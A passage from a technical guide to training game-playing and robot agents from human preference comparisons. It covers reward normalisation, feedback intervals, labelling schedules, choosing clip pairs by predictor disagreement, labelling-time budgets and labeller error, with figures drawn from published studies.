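They added this bonus to PEBBLE on several robot arm tasks. With 10,000 synthetic comparisons, the success rate at sweeping an object into a hole rose from 80% to 100%. With 5,000, the success rate at unlocking a door rose from 66% to 80%. But each version was run only five times, and one failed run is enough to lower a success rate from 100% to 80%. The bonus also, by design, leads the agent to where the predictor is least reliable. That seems useful only if the labeller soon sees clips from those places, so the bonus would be a poor addition to a run after the comparisons have stopped.

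### When the reward's scale moves

The normalisation described earlier, which gives the predicted rewards a fixed mean and standard deviation, also protects the agent from changes in the scale of the predictor's outputs. As comparisons accumulate, the raw outputs may grow. If their standard deviation doubled and the program passed them to the agent unchanged, every estimate of future reward would suddenly be about half what it should be. The entropy bonus would count for half as much relative to the reward, so the agent would explore less for no good reason.

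When the labelled clips include more good play, their average predicted reward rises, and normalisation subtracts that higher average from the reward at every step. With γ = 0.99, a drop of 0.01 per step lowers the expected discounted future reward by 1. This doesn't change which behaviour is best, as long as the agent can't end an episode, but the agent's estimates of future reward are wrong until they adjust. Recalculating the mean and standard deviation only at set times, as Ibarz and colleagues did, at least keeps the reward steady in between.

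Liang and colleagues also limit the reward's range. The last layer of their predictor keeps every output between −1 and 1, so no situation can earn an enormous reward by mistake. Ibarz and colleagues tried to make the agent less sensitive to the reward's scale by having it estimate the distribution of possible future rewards instead of the average, but they couldn't get this to train stably.

### How long to keep old comparisons

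The predictor needs to learn from new comparisons quickly enough to keep up with the agent, which gets harder as old comparisons accumulate. Ibarz and colleagues kept every comparison and trained the predictor on 6,250 batches of 16 after each round. Ignoring held-out data, each comparison was used about 200 times per round when there were 500, but only about 15 times when there were 6,800.

On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward predictor on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that it would give enough weight to new ones, which may come from a different kind of play. At the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, the newest 500 were 17% of the training data, instead of the 9% they would have been with all 5,500.

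Dropping old comparisons risks making the predictor forget what it learned from them. By the end of that run, it had stopped training on the oldest 2,500 comparisons, including all 500 from random play, whose clips show the most basic mistakes. Once a Pong agent rarely misses the ball, recent clips contain few misses, and without the old ones, little prevents the predicted reward for a miss from drifting upwards. The agent could then start missing again. The labeller would eventually see this and correct it, but would have to judge the same kind of mistake a second time.

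This risk was probably small in the 2017 runs. Labelling slowed as training went on, so the last 3,000 comparisons still covered more than 80% of the run. A limit of 300 in a project with 550 comparisons would be riskier, because with so few clips a whole type of mistake could disappear from the data. Neither Atari study tested the limit on its own, and both approaches produced agents that learned.

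For a project with fewer than about 3,000 comparisons, keeping all of them is simpler, and the 2017 limit wouldn't have removed any. If the predictor is slow to respond to new answers, the builder could draw half of each training batch from the latest few hundred comparisons and half from the full set. This would give new answers more weight without deleting old ones, but no study cited here has tested it.

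A predictor can also stop learning for reasons unrelated to old comparisons. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a predictor that first learned a reward from demonstrations and then switched to learning from comparisons. At the switch, the gradient for its weights fell almost to zero, and the predictor stopped improving. The paper's solution is to keep the first reward fixed and add a correction learned by a second network. Agents trained this way did far better than those whose predictor had stalled. A builder who starts the predictor from anything other than random weights should check that its outputs still change after the first new batch of comparisons.

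## Setting the feedback interval

The feedback interval is the amount of training the agent does between one batch of comparisons and the next. Setting it means choosing three numbers:

- **Agent steps between batches.** These determine how far the agent's play can move away from the clips the labeller has judged.
- **Comparisons per batch.** These determine how much new information the predictor gets.
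- **Predictor updates per batch.** These determine how thoroughly the predictor learns from the new answers before the agent goes back to training.

Ibarz and colleagues set the numbers of agent steps, comparisons and predictor updates separately. In each of 500 rounds, their agent trained for 100,000 steps, a synthetic labeller answered between about 53 and 5 comparisons depending on the stage of the run, and the predictor then trained on 6,250 batches of 16 stored comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues, who used ratings instead of comparisons, collected 10 ratings at a time in most of their tasks and gave the predictor 1,000 updates.

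Changing only the feedback interval or only the batch size also changes the total number of comparisons, which makes the result easy to misread. Suppose an agent trains for 5 million steps and the labeller answers 50 comparisons every 250,000 steps, or 1,000 in all. Doubling the interval to 500,000 steps without changing the batch cuts the total to 500. If the agent then does worse, the cause could be the longer interval or the smaller number of comparisons. A fair test of the interval would also double the batch to 100, keeping the total at 1,000.

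The builder can measure predictor training in batches or in passes through the stored comparisons. AE Studio's program makes a fixed number of passes, so each round takes longer as the comparisons accumulate. Ten passes take about 313 batches of 16 with 500 comparisons and 625 with 1,000. With a fixed number of batches, every round takes the same time but repeats each comparison less often as the data grow. Passes are simpler for a small project because the builder doesn't have to recalculate anything when the number of comparisons changes.

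### Intervals that are too long or too short

During a long interval, the agent keeps optimising a predictor that was fitted to its earlier play. The frozen predictors described in the previous section are the extreme case, because their interval never ends.

A long interval also means that people judge old clips. In the Atari runs with human labellers, labelling sessions were about six hours apart, and the agent trained for about 1.2 million steps between them. The program picked clips from every stretch of 100,000 steps, so the average clip was probably about 600,000 steps old when somebody watched it. The predictor meanwhile kept training on the comparisons it already had. Before the first session, it would have gone through each of the 500 initial comparisons about 2,400 times (ignoring held-out data), so it could easily have memorised them.

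Even so, the long interval doesn't seem to have hurt scores much. The synthetic labeller answered after every 100,000 steps, 12 times as often as the human labellers, yet scores were similar in most games. Human answers gave clearly worse results in three games, but Ibarz and colleagues blame the labellers' priorities and mistakes described earlier. This isn't a clean test of the interval, because people and programs also judge clips differently and each game had only one human run. But it suggests that an interval can be much longer than the ideal without ruining the run.

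If the interval is too short, the agent hardly changes between batches and the labeller sees the same play again. In 1,000 agent steps, the A2C agent described earlier makes 12 updates and plays for just over a minute in total. That is enough for 40 clips, and a batch of ten comparisons would use half of them. In 100,000 steps, the same agent makes 1,250 updates and plays for nearly two hours.

Short intervals also change the reward often without giving the predictor much new data. Each round of training shifts the predictor's outputs slightly, and the agent then has to adjust its estimates of future reward. Near the end of the 2018 runs, each round added about five comparisons to a store of almost 6,800, less than 0.1%, so most of the change in the predictor probably came from further training on old comparisons. Larger batches at longer intervals might have worked just as well by then,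 but the study didn't test this.

### Running the parts at the same time

In an asynchronous system, such as the one from 2017, the agent, the labelling page and the predictor run at the same time. Unless the program limits the rate of questions, the feedback interval depends on how quickly the labeller answers and how quickly the computer runs the game.

Rahtz's program trained a Pong agent for 20 million steps in about 13 hours on a 16-core machine, or roughly 430 steps a second. A synthetic labeller answered the comparisons in that run. A person taking seven seconds per answer would have supplied one comparison every 3,000 steps, or about 33 per 100,000 steps. On a machine four times as fast, the same person would supply only about eight per 100,000.

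The parts also have to exchange data without making each other wait. Rahtz used two queues with different rules. The first carries clips from the agent to the labelling program. The agent adds a clip only when this queue is empty and otherwise discards it, so the agent never waits. Losing clips does no harm, because the agent produces far more than anyone could watch.

The second queue carries comparisons to the predictor. Each comparison takes a person several seconds, so the program never discards one. If the queue is full, labelling pauses until there is room. A background thread moves new comparisons from the queue into the predictor's store, even while the predictor is training.

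Between questions, the labelling program spends half a second adding new clips to a collection, then draws the next pair from it. A builder who copies this design should make sure the program eventually removes old clips, or the labeller may be judging play from long ago. The agent has its own copy of the reward network, which the program updates automatically as the predictor trains, so the agent's reward changes in many small steps instead of occasional large ones.

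The main weakness of this design is that the agent keeps training when the labeller stops. If the labeller took an hour's break, the Pong agent would train for another 1.5 million steps without any new answers. The predictor would also keep training on the same comparisons and could start to memorise them. One person can't avoid these gaps the way a team of contractors can.

### Taking turns

AE Studio designed its program to avoid this problem. The program is synchronous, which means that the parts take turns:

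1. The current agent plays, and the program collects a batch of clip pairs.
2. The labeller compares every pair in the batch. Nothing trains during this time.
3. The predictor trains for a fixed number of passes through the comparisons.
4. The agent trains for a fixed number of iterations, and the program returns to step 1.

The labeller can stop halfway through a batch and come back the next day to find the agent and the predictor unchanged. But the computer sits idle during labelling, and the labeller has nothing to do during training. For a small game, this wastes little time. At 430 steps a second, 250,000 steps take about ten minutes, which is a reasonable break between batches.

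The reward predictor and the agent's training code together take up fewer than 600 lines in a single file, short enough for one person to read. The user runs one command to collect the first pairs, labels them in a web browser, runs a second command to fit the predictor, and a third to start the alternating rounds. The CartPole example in *ae rlhf* uses only five pairs before the first fit, which is enough to check that the program works, but the first batches in published work were far larger.

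AE Studio's CartPole agent needed two rounds, and the labelling and training together took less than 30 minutes. (As discussed earlier, the game's episode endings may have helped.)

The Atari results were weaker. The Pong agent learned to keep its paddle in the lower half of the screen, where it returned the ball fairly well, but it lost the point whenever the ball came through the upper half. In Donkey Kong, where the player has to climb a series of ladders, the agent learned to run towards the first ladder and then got stuck near it.

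AE Studio believes that more training would probably have fixed both agents, but it chose not to spend the time because the program was meant for teaching. Its Donkey Kong result casts some doubt on this, because that agent was still stuck in the same place after much more training. Another possible cause is the lack of exploration described earlier, which would leave the labeller without clips of the paddle in the upper half of the screen. The two agents may also have received too few comparisons, but AE Studio doesn't say how many they received.

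The results therefore show that taking turns is practical for one person, but not that it produces better agents than running everything at once. No study cited here compares the two on the same game. An asynchronous program can get much of the same protection by pausing the agent and the predictor whenever too many steps have passed since the last answer.

### The declining schedule in numbers

The label schedule determines how the comparisons are spread over the run. In the full schedule used by Ibarz and colleagues, the labeller answered 500 initial comparisons and then 6,300 more while the agent trained for 50 million steps. The rate of asking was roughly proportional to

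5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of agent steps so far. This fraction starts at 1, falls to a half after 5 million steps and ends at 1/11.

To turn the fraction into numbers of comparisons, multiply it by a constant k and choose k so that the total over the run is 6,300. Adding up the rate over all 50 million steps means integrating it:

6,300 = k × 5,000,000 × ln(55,000,000 / 5,000,000) = k × 5,000,000 × ln 11

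This gives k = 0.000525 comparisons per step, or about 53 per 100,000 steps at the start. The number of comparisons between the start of training and step T is

C(T) = 2,627 × ln(1 + T / 5,000,000)

The table uses these formulas. The real batches must have differed slightly, because the published formula is approximate and each batch had to contain a whole number of comparisons.

| Agent steps so far | Current rate per 100,000 steps | Comparisons so far, after the first 500 | Share of the 6,300 |
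|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 million | 26 | 1,821 | 29% |
| 10 million | 18 | 2,886 | 46% |
| 20 million | 11 | 4,228 | 67% |
| 30 million | 8 | 5,112 | 81% |
| 50 million | 5 | 6,300 | 100% |

Under the declining schedule, the labeller has answered half of the 6,300 comparisons by step 11.6 million, less than a quarter of the way through the run. An even schedule would have 12.6 comparisons every 100,000 steps. The declining schedule's rate is higher than that until about step 16 million and lower afterwards.

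With a labeling session every 1.2 million steps, the smooth formula gives about 565 comparisons in the first session and 58 in the last. At the 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, the first session takes 45 minutes and the last less than five. But a run has about 42 of these sessions, one every six hours for more than ten days. Someone working alone would have to pause the agent, accept a longer interval or get up at night to label.

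New mistakes also take longer to correct late in the run, when the comparison rate is low. Suppose the predictor needs 50 comparisons to learn that a new behaviour is bad. Collecting them takes about 100,000 steps at the start of the run, but about 860,000 if the behaviour appears at step 40 million. An even schedule would take about 400,000 steps at any stage.

A schedule can also reduce feedback over time by spacing out the sessions instead of shrinking them. If every session had 200 comparisons, the same formula would put the first one about 400,000 steps into training, and the gap between sessions would grow to nearly 4 million steps by the end. That would cut the number of sessions from 42 to about 31. But the agent would train for much longer between checks on its play, so shrinking the sessions is safer when the labeller has time for the extra ones.

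For a shorter run, replacing the 5,000,000 in the fraction with a tenth of the run's length keeps the schedule's shape the same. If the run is divided into ten equal parts, they receive, in order, 29%, 17%, 12%, 9%, 8%, 6%, 6%, 5%, 4% and 4% of the comparisons. If 600 comparisons remain after the first batch, the labeller answers about 173 in the first part and 24 in the last.

### Equal batches

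Rahtz asked for comparisons at a constant rate and succeeded in all three of his tasks. He didn't try a declining rate, so his results show only that one wasn't necessary for those tasks.

Rapidata's *Landing the Lunar Lander with Human Feedback* describes a run with equal batches after the first. LunarLander is a simple game in which a spacecraft has to land upright between two flags. Rapidata, which sells labelling by large groups of people, collected 500 comparisons at the start and 200 more after every 500,000 steps. The agent trained with PPO for 10 million steps and used 4,300 comparisons in total. That works out to 19 later batches, which makes sense because a 20th would have arrived when training was over.

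By the end of the run, the agent consistently landed slowly. The learned reward for firing the main engine near the ground grew between the halfway point and the end, which Rapidata links to the agent's increasingly cautious landings. Rapidata thinks the game's own reward, which discourages use of the main engine, would have produced behaviour closer to the agent's three quarters of the way through.

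Late comparisons can therefore still change what the agent does, although not always for the better. People judged which craft was more likely to land slowly, and an agent that keeps learning from their answers could become slower than anyone wanted. Saving a copy of the agent after every round lets the builder go back to an earlier version. Rapidata's account is promotional and gives no scores, so it shows that the schedule can work but not how well.

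The table compares these intervals with those in the B-Pref benchmark by Lee and colleagues, where robots learned with PEBBLE from a synthetic labeller. The batch sizes for the human Atari sessions come from the smooth formula.

| Set-up | Agent steps between batches | Comparisons per batch | Comparisons per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, synthetic labeller | 100,000 | 53 falling to 5 | 53 falling to 5 |
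| Ibarz and colleagues, human labellers | About 1.2 million | 565 falling to 58 | 47 falling to 5 |
| Rapidata, LunarLander | 500,000 | 200 | 40 |
| Lee and colleagues, two-legged robot | 20,000 | 50 to 200 | 250 to 1,000 |
| Lee and colleagues, four-legged robot | 30,000 | 50 to 200 | 167 to 667 |
| Lee and colleagues, robot arm | 5,000 | 50 or 100 | 1,000 or 2,000 |

The robots received many more comparisons per step than the game-playing agents. One reason is that PEBBLE reuses stored play, so its agents can change a lot in a few thousand steps. The robot-arm schedule also depends on having a program as the labeller, because a budget of 20,000 comparisons in batches of 100 requires 200 sessions. A builder therefore shouldn't copy an interval from a study with a different kind of agent.

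The feedback interval should be measured in agent steps, not episodes, if episodes can vary in length. Ten CartPole episodes might last 200 steps in total when the agent keeps dropping the pole and 5,000 steps once it can balance it.

### Should the rate decline?

Neither Atari study compared its declining schedule with an even one. Lee and colleagues made such a comparison in the B-Pref test described earlier, which used equal, shrinking and growing batches. Neither shrinking nor growing batches brought a large gain in most tasks, and Lee and colleagues conclude that both were less effective than equal batches. They show the results as learning curves and don't say how large the differences were.

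It isn't clear how steep their declining schedule was. They say the batch size was roughly proportional to T / (t + T), where t is the current step and T is the length of an episode. For the walking robots, an episode is about 1,000 steps and sessions were at least 20,000 steps apart, so this formula would put almost 90% of the comparisons in the first batch. But they also say the declining schedule only doubled the first batch, so the real decline was probably much gentler than the formula implies. It may also have been gentler than the Atari schedule, which puts nearly three times as many comparisons into the first tenth of the run as an even schedule would.

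Kharyal and colleagues (2026) ask for feedback more often early in training than later. They argue that early feedback reduces the influence of the predictor's random starting weights. Longer gaps later in training give the agent more time to adapt to each new version of the reward, which makes the next clips more informative for training the predictor.

The R4 paper's own tests only weakly support the declining schedule, so this conflicts with B-Pref less than it first appears to. R4, which learns from ratings, did about as well in two of three tasks with both the schedule and its special way of choosing clips removed. Using either one alone was enough to maintain performance, and using both improved it slightly. The paper also tried the declining schedule on the methods it compared with R4, most of which learn from comparisons. Those methods performed about the same as with their usual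 even schedule, or worse.

Several other differences make it hard to combine the two studies:

- R4 learns from ratings of single clips, whereas PEBBLE learns from comparisons.
- Kharyal and colleagues changed the time between sessions, while Lee and colleagues changed the number of comparisons in each session.
- The PEBBLE agents in B-Pref explored before the first comparisons, so their early clips were already varied. This could make extra early feedback less useful than it would be for an agent that starts with random play.
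- Both studies used simulated robots and labellers without mistakes, while the Atari studies used screen images and much longer runs.

For comparisons, the available tests slightly favour an even schedule, but they used robot tasks and the differences seem small. A declining schedule might still be better on Atari, where the agent starts from random play and its behaviour probably changes most early in the run. Until somebody tests this, equal batches are a sensible default because they're easy to plan and let the labeller catch problems late in the run. Some comparisons are also worth holding back, since the builder can't predict when the agent will start doing something new.

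### Choosing and adjusting the interval

None of the studies cited here tests a rule for changing the interval during a run, but Lee and colleagues suggest future research on schedules that adapt to the agent. The following procedure is a simple version of such a schedule that one person can carry out by hand, with Pong as the example.

1. Find out how fast the agent learns. If the game has a score, train one agent on the true score and save a video every few hundred thousand steps. The time it takes for the play to look clearly different is a good first interval. If there is no score, start with about 5% of the planned run. Rapidata's interval was 5% of its run, and the one for the human Atari labellers was 2.4%.

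2. Divide up the comparisons. Suppose the Pong agent will train for 20 million steps and the labeller can answer 1,000 comparisons after the first batch. An interval of 1 million steps gives 19 useful sessions, not counting the end of the run. Keep 250 comparisons in reserve and divide the other 750 equally, which gives about 40 per session. CartPole may need only two or three sessions.

3. Test the predictor on each new batch before training on it, as with the first batch, and compare the result with its accuracy on the held-out comparisons from earlier batches. Forty answers are too few for a precise figure, since at 80% accuracy the standard error is about six percentage points. It is better to combine two or three batches before changing anything.

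4. Shorten the interval if the predictor does much worse on the new answers. For example, if it gets 82% of the held-out answers right but only 60% of the latest 80, the agent has probably moved into play that the predictor doesn't understand. Halve the interval, keep the batches at 40 and take the extra comparisons from the reserve.

5. Check that the new pairs aren't just harder to judge. As the agent improves, both clips in a pair may show good play, and the predictor's accuracy can fall even though its reward is fine. If the labeller hesitated over most of the pairs that the predictor got wrong, a shorter interval won't help much. If the labeller found them obvious, the predictor has a real gap.

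6. Lengthen the interval if the predictor does equally well on old and new answers for several batches and the clips look familiar. Double the interval and keep the batch size the same. This saves comparisons, which go into the reserve.

7. Don't wait for the next session if something looks wrong. When the agent starts repeating one odd behaviour or the predicted reward suddenly jumps, pause training and label an extra batch from the latest play.

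8. Leave enough training after the last batch for the agent to learn from it, and watch the agent again before accepting the result. If it has found a new way to exploit the predictor by then, use what is left of the reserve and train for another interval.

In CartPole, or any game where the predictor's input is a short list of numbers, the builder can also look at what each batch changed. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) replaces the neural network with a tree of yes-or-no tests. For CartPole, one test might be whether the pole leans more than a certain angle to the right. The answers place each moment of play in one of a limited number of regions, and every moment in the same region gets the same reward.

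The algorithm refines the tree as new comparisons arrive, so the builder can see which tests and rewards are new. A batch that adds a sensible distinction, such as a lower reward near the edge of the track, was clearly useful. If several batches in a row leave the tree almost unchanged, the agent may not be producing any new behaviour for the labeller to compare, and the interval can probably be longer. The tree may also have reached its maximum number of regions, so the builder should check this before asking for fewer comparisons.

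## Choosing clips and budgeting human time

In published projects, people answered between 500 and 1,200 comparisons an hour. A builder with only a few hours of human time can try to learn more from each answer by choosing which pairs to show, or look for ways to train the agent with fewer answers. The evidence that choosing the pairs helps is mixed.

### Picking pairs by disagreement

An answer teaches the predictor little if the predictor could already foresee it. Suppose the predictor gives the left clip a probability p of winning. The expected information in the labeller's answer is then

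H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely outcomes. A pair with p = 0.5 offers one bit and a pair with p = 0.95 offers 0.29, so the first question is worth more than three of the second.

But a predictor may give a probability near 0.5 either because it hasn't learned which clip is better or because it has learned that they are equally good. In the second case, asking a person to compare them is a waste of time. Separating these cases takes several predictors. If they have all learned that the clips are equally good, they all give about 0.5. If they haven't learned which is better, their outputs tend to differ.

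Christiano and colleagues normally used three predictors for this. If the labeller has time for 50 comparisons, the method goes as follows:

1. The program draws 500 pairs of clips at random, ten times as many as it needs.
2. Each predictor calculates the probability that the labeller will prefer the left clip.
3. The program calculates the variance of the three probabilities for each pair.
4. The labeller sees the 50 pairs with the highest variance.

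Here are four invented pairs from Pong, with the left clip first:

| Pair | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Variance | Bits, from predictor 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: point won, point lost | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.0009 | 0.29 |
| B: two quiet rallies | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| C: unfamiliar shot, quiet rally | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.0817 | 0.47 |
| D: fast return, slow return | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.0150 | 0.81 |

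Ranking by disagreement among the three predictors puts C first and B last. If we used only predictor 1 and ranked by how uncertain its answer was, B would come first, although all three predictors rate the clips in B as equal.

Selecting clips takes little compute, because the three predictors are small networks that quickly make the 75,000 predictions needed (25 steps in each of 1,000 clips, for each predictor). Training three predictors instead of one adds more compute than the selection does.

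Christiano and colleagues call the variance across predictors a crude approximation. Predictors can disagree strongly about something that will never matter to the agent, so the program would ideally estimate how useful each answer would be.

### Mixed results

Christiano and colleagues compared selecting clips by disagreement with choosing them at random, using five runs for each robot task and three for each Atari game. In some tasks, selecting by disagreement made the agent worse. Their main runs with human labellers all selected clips by disagreement, so those runs can't show whether it helped.

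A year later, Ibarz and colleagues found that selection by disagreement was no better than random choice and slowed the predictor's updates, so they dropped it. Rahtz dropped it too, because training seemed more likely to succeed with random pairs in his early experiments. Neither published scores for this comparison.

The B-Pref benchmark gave the opposite result when Lee and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, with ten runs for each way of choosing pairs. Selecting by disagreement and selecting by a single predictor's uncertainty worked better than random choice. Spreading the chosen pairs as widely as possible over the recorded play was slower and no better than random choice. Combining this spread with uncertainty did worse than uncertainty alone.

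When the synthetic labeller could answer "tie", the uncertain pairs produced more ties than random pairs, but the agents trained on the uncertain pairs still scored higher. This suggests that hard comparisons can be worth asking for even if many of the answers are ties.

The robot's predictor received a short list of numbers, while the Atari predictors learned from screen images. Uncertainty estimates may be less reliable with images. The benchmark's result also comes from one task and an error-free labeller, so it may not hold for Pong.

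### Why the chosen clips can be odd

Predictors disagree most about situations they have rarely seen. Some of these are important, such as a new shot that wins points, but others are only strange. Suppose 10 of the 500 candidate pairs show the pause between two Pong matches, and the predictors have no labelled examples of it. Those 10 pairs could easily have the highest variance, in which case they would take up 20% of the labeller's batch despite being only 2% of the candidates.

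Rahtz suggests that the results may be poor because the labeller sees too many strange examples and too few ordinary ones. He also considers that it may be because three predictors give a poor estimate of uncertainty.

"Can't tell" answers could make the problem worse. The program discards them, so the predictors learn nothing about the confusing clip and still disagree about it next time, and similar clips keep being selected. A builder who uses selection should count the "can't tell" answers and stop showing any type of clip that keeps producing them.

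Selection also distorts the accuracy test that earlier sections used to decide when to stop labelling and how often to ask for more. A predictor will do badly on pairs chosen because they are hard, even if it handles typical play well. At least part of each batch should be chosen at random so that the builder can measure accuracy on ordinary pairs.

You can compare choosing clips by disagreement with choosing them at random without collecting new labels. With 500 saved comparisons, you can fit three predictors to 200, set aside 100 as a test and select from the other 200. You would add the 50 on which the predictors disagree most to the training data, refit the predictors and measure their accuracy on the test, then repeat this with 50 random comparisons instead. The standard error on 100 answers is about four percentage points, so only a large difference is meaningful. The test also covers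 only past play, so it can't show whether selection would train a better agent.

### Looking for promising clips as well as uncertain ones

*UBP2*, the 2026 method that needs no first batch of comparisons, favours pairs with high predicted reward as well as high uncertainty. It ranks pairs from the whole store of recorded play instead of a small random sample.

Favouring clips with high predicted reward helps the labeller catch useless, overrated behaviour before the agent adopts it. Clips whose predicted reward is low but uncertain matter less because the agent is already avoiding the behaviour they show.

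*UBP2* reports an average success rate of 76% over ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 61 to 63% for three other methods. These averages cover the whole of training, so they depend on how quickly a method learns as well as how well it finishes. Without the new selection rule, the average was 69%.

The rule therefore added about seven percentage points, or roughly half of the difference. The agent also plans its movements to reach situations where its predictions are uncertain, which probably explains much of the rest. Success was higher with the rule in all ten tasks, but more than a third of the total gain came from one task, sweeping an object into a hole. Success there rose from 11% to 36%. On some of the harder tasks, the rule also did better than selecting by disagreement or by one predictor's uncertainty. Selecting by one predictor's uncertainty led to an average success rate of only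 0.1% at opening a door, although a similar method had worked well for the four-legged robot in B-Pref.

These experiments again used a synthetic labeller and numerical inputs. They mostly measured success with a fixed number of answers, so we can't convert the gain into hours saved. Random pairs are the better choice for a first build on Pong or CartPole because they need only one predictor, and there is no convincing evidence that selection would reduce the labelling in either game.

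### From comparisons to hours

The 2017 contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. Ibarz and colleagues used 4.8 seconds (750 an hour) in their calculations, and Rahtz took about seven seconds (about 500 an hour). Rahtz had to type a letter into a terminal, which may have been slower than pressing an arrow key.

| Comparisons | 3 seconds each | 5 seconds each | 750 an hour | 500 an hour |
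|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 min | 42 min | 40 min | 1 h |
| 1,133 | 57 min | 1 h 34 min | 1 h 31 min | 2 h 16 min |
| 1,700 | 1 h 25 min | 2 h 22 min | 2 h 16 min | 3 h 24 min |
| 3,400 | 2 h 50 min | 4 h 43 min | 4 h 32 min | 6 h 48 min |
| 6,800 | 5 h 40 min | 9 h 27 min | 9 h 4 min | 13 h 36 min |

The fastest speed is realistic for practised labellers. Christiano and colleagues report that their largest human experiments took up to five hours, and 5,500 comparisons in five hours is one every 3.3 seconds. But the times above don't include breaks, and tired labellers probably make more mistakes.

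The largest of these budgets covers at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.68%. At 750 comparisons an hour, the agent plays for about 100 hours for each hour of human labelling.

Christiano and colleagues also estimated the financial cost. They rented a machine with 16 processors and a graphics card for about $700 a month, so a day of training cost about $25. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took five hours of labour, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were similar, they argued that further reductions in the number of comparisons were already bringing diminishing returns.

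That argument is weaker for a small project. CartPole trains on an ordinary laptop for almost nothing, so labelling is nearly the whole cost. People who do their own labelling may also value their time at more than the minimum wage. At $30 an hour and 750 comparisons an hour, the same 5,000 comparisons would cost $200.

### What fewer comparisons cost

Ibarz and colleagues tested four budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. They ran each setting three times with synthetic answers.

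Agents without demonstrations didn't consistently benefit from larger budgets. In the scores given earlier, cutting the budget from 6,800 to 3,400 comparisons hurt performance in three games but improved it in BeamRider and Qbert. More comparisons didn't improve scores in the three games that are hardest to explore. With demonstrations, scores rose in more games as the budget grew.

The last column of the table converts the time spent recording demonstrations into the number of comparisons someone could answer in that time, at 750 an hour.

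| Game | More comparisons, no demonstrations | More comparisons, with demonstrations | Recording time, in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Little effect, already wins with few | Little effect with synthetic answers, clear gain with human ones | 250 |
| Enduro | Score rises | No gain | 580 |
| BeamRider | Best with a small budget, then falls | Score rises | 540 |
| Breakout | No clear trend | No clear trend | 150 |
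| Seaquest | No clear trend | No clear trend | 800 |
| Qbert | No consistent gain | Score rises | 1,050 |
| Hero | No gain | Score rises | 460 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | No progress at any budget | Score rises | 250 |
| Private Eye | No progress at any budget | Score rises, but needs automatic comparisons | 150 |

Breakout scores are especially noisy because they depend on whether the agent happens to discover that it can send the ball behind the wall. In Seaquest, the agent never learns to surface, which limits its score at every budget. More labels won't reliably fix either problem.

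Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed, and they saved more in Qbert. There, recorded demonstrations combined with 1,133 comparisons worked better than 6,800 comparisons alone, and would take a person just under three hours instead of nine.

This calculation leaves out the time it takes to become good at the game. A builder who has never played Qbert might need many hours of practice to make recordings as useful as the expert tester's.

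When the agent also had demonstrations, about 1,000 comparisons were enough for it to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Beating imitation is a low standard in games such as Breakout, where imitation works badly, but the result shows that an hour or two of human time can make a difference.

### How human answers compare with a program's

Most of these budgets come from tests with synthetic labellers, and training usually takes more comparisons from a person to get the same result. In most of the 2017 Atari games, human answers did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often only matched synthetic runs that used 40% fewer labels. On that basis, 5,500 human answers are equivalent to about 3,300 synthetic ones, and a plan that works with 1,000 synthetic answers needs about 1,700 human ones. On the simulated robots, human answers ranged from half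 as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they were better.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference in Atari: people make mistakes, different contractors may judge by different standards, and contractors work at uneven rates, which can concentrate their answers in a narrow part of the agent's training. In a robot task, one contractor who departed from the usual schedule caused irregular progress. A person labeling alone avoids the problem of differing standards but can easily work unevenly, for example by answering 400 comparisons on a free afternoon and none for the rest of the run.

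The 2018 labellers' mistake rate of 5 to 10% removes a surprising amount of information from their comparisons. If a labeller gives the wrong answer with probability e, a comparison can provide at most 1 − H(e) bits, where H is the formula given earlier. This is 0.71 bits with 5% mistakes and 0.53 bits with 10%, compared with 1 bit with none. At 750 comparisons an hour, the labeller provides at most 400 to 540 bits an hour, which is consistent with Ibarz and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred.

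A mistake rate of 8% would remove 40% of the information, matching the gap between human and synthetic answers in the 2017 study. This may well be a coincidence, because similar mistake rates had little effect on Ibarz and colleagues' synthetic runs in most games other than Montezuma's Revenge.

In the B-Pref benchmark, however, agents often did badly when 10% of the answers were wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that Ibarz and colleagues' predictor allowed for random answers and the benchmark's did not. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, which replaces a stored answer of (1, 0) with a less certain one, such as (0.95, 0.05), but it didn't help.

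Their benchmark also contains synthetic labellers that imitate other human weaknesses. One declares a tie when two clips have similar scores, and one skips pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour. Another gives more weight to the end of a clip. With its discount of 0.9 per step, the first step of a 25-step clip would count 8% as much as the last. On the four-legged robot, agents learned better from the labellers that used ties or skipped pairs than from one that always picked a winner. This result supports keeping all four answer buttons.

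### Mistakes that follow a pattern

People make more mistakes when two clips look alike or when an important detail is hard to see. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested how much this matters by making a synthetic labeller answer 10% to 40% of comparisons wrongly. In some runs the mistakes were random, and in others they depended on what the clips showed.

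The agents learned with RIME, a method that removes or reverses answers that strongly contradict the predictor. RIME can catch a random mistake on an obvious pair, but a mistake on a pair with nearly equal predicted totals is hard to detect because it contradicts the predictor only slightly. On a simulated running robot with 30% wrong answers, the final score was 473 when the mistakes were random and 182 when they fell on the pairs with the closest predicted totals. On a walking robot, random mistakes gave the lower score, 363 compared with 498.

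At the more realistic error rate of 10%, patterned mistakes did more harm than random ones in 83% of the cases across three robots. The differences were often small compared with the variation between runs, with only five runs of each. RIME was often not the best choice. On the running robot, at least one method with no defence against mistakes beat it in 94% of the settings. A small project therefore has little reason to add a filter for wrong answers.

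The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula allows for mistakes on close pairs, but not for a labeller repeatedly missing the same hidden detail. If the ball in Pong is hard to see against one part of the court, more comparisons won't correct the error, but a larger or clearer video might.

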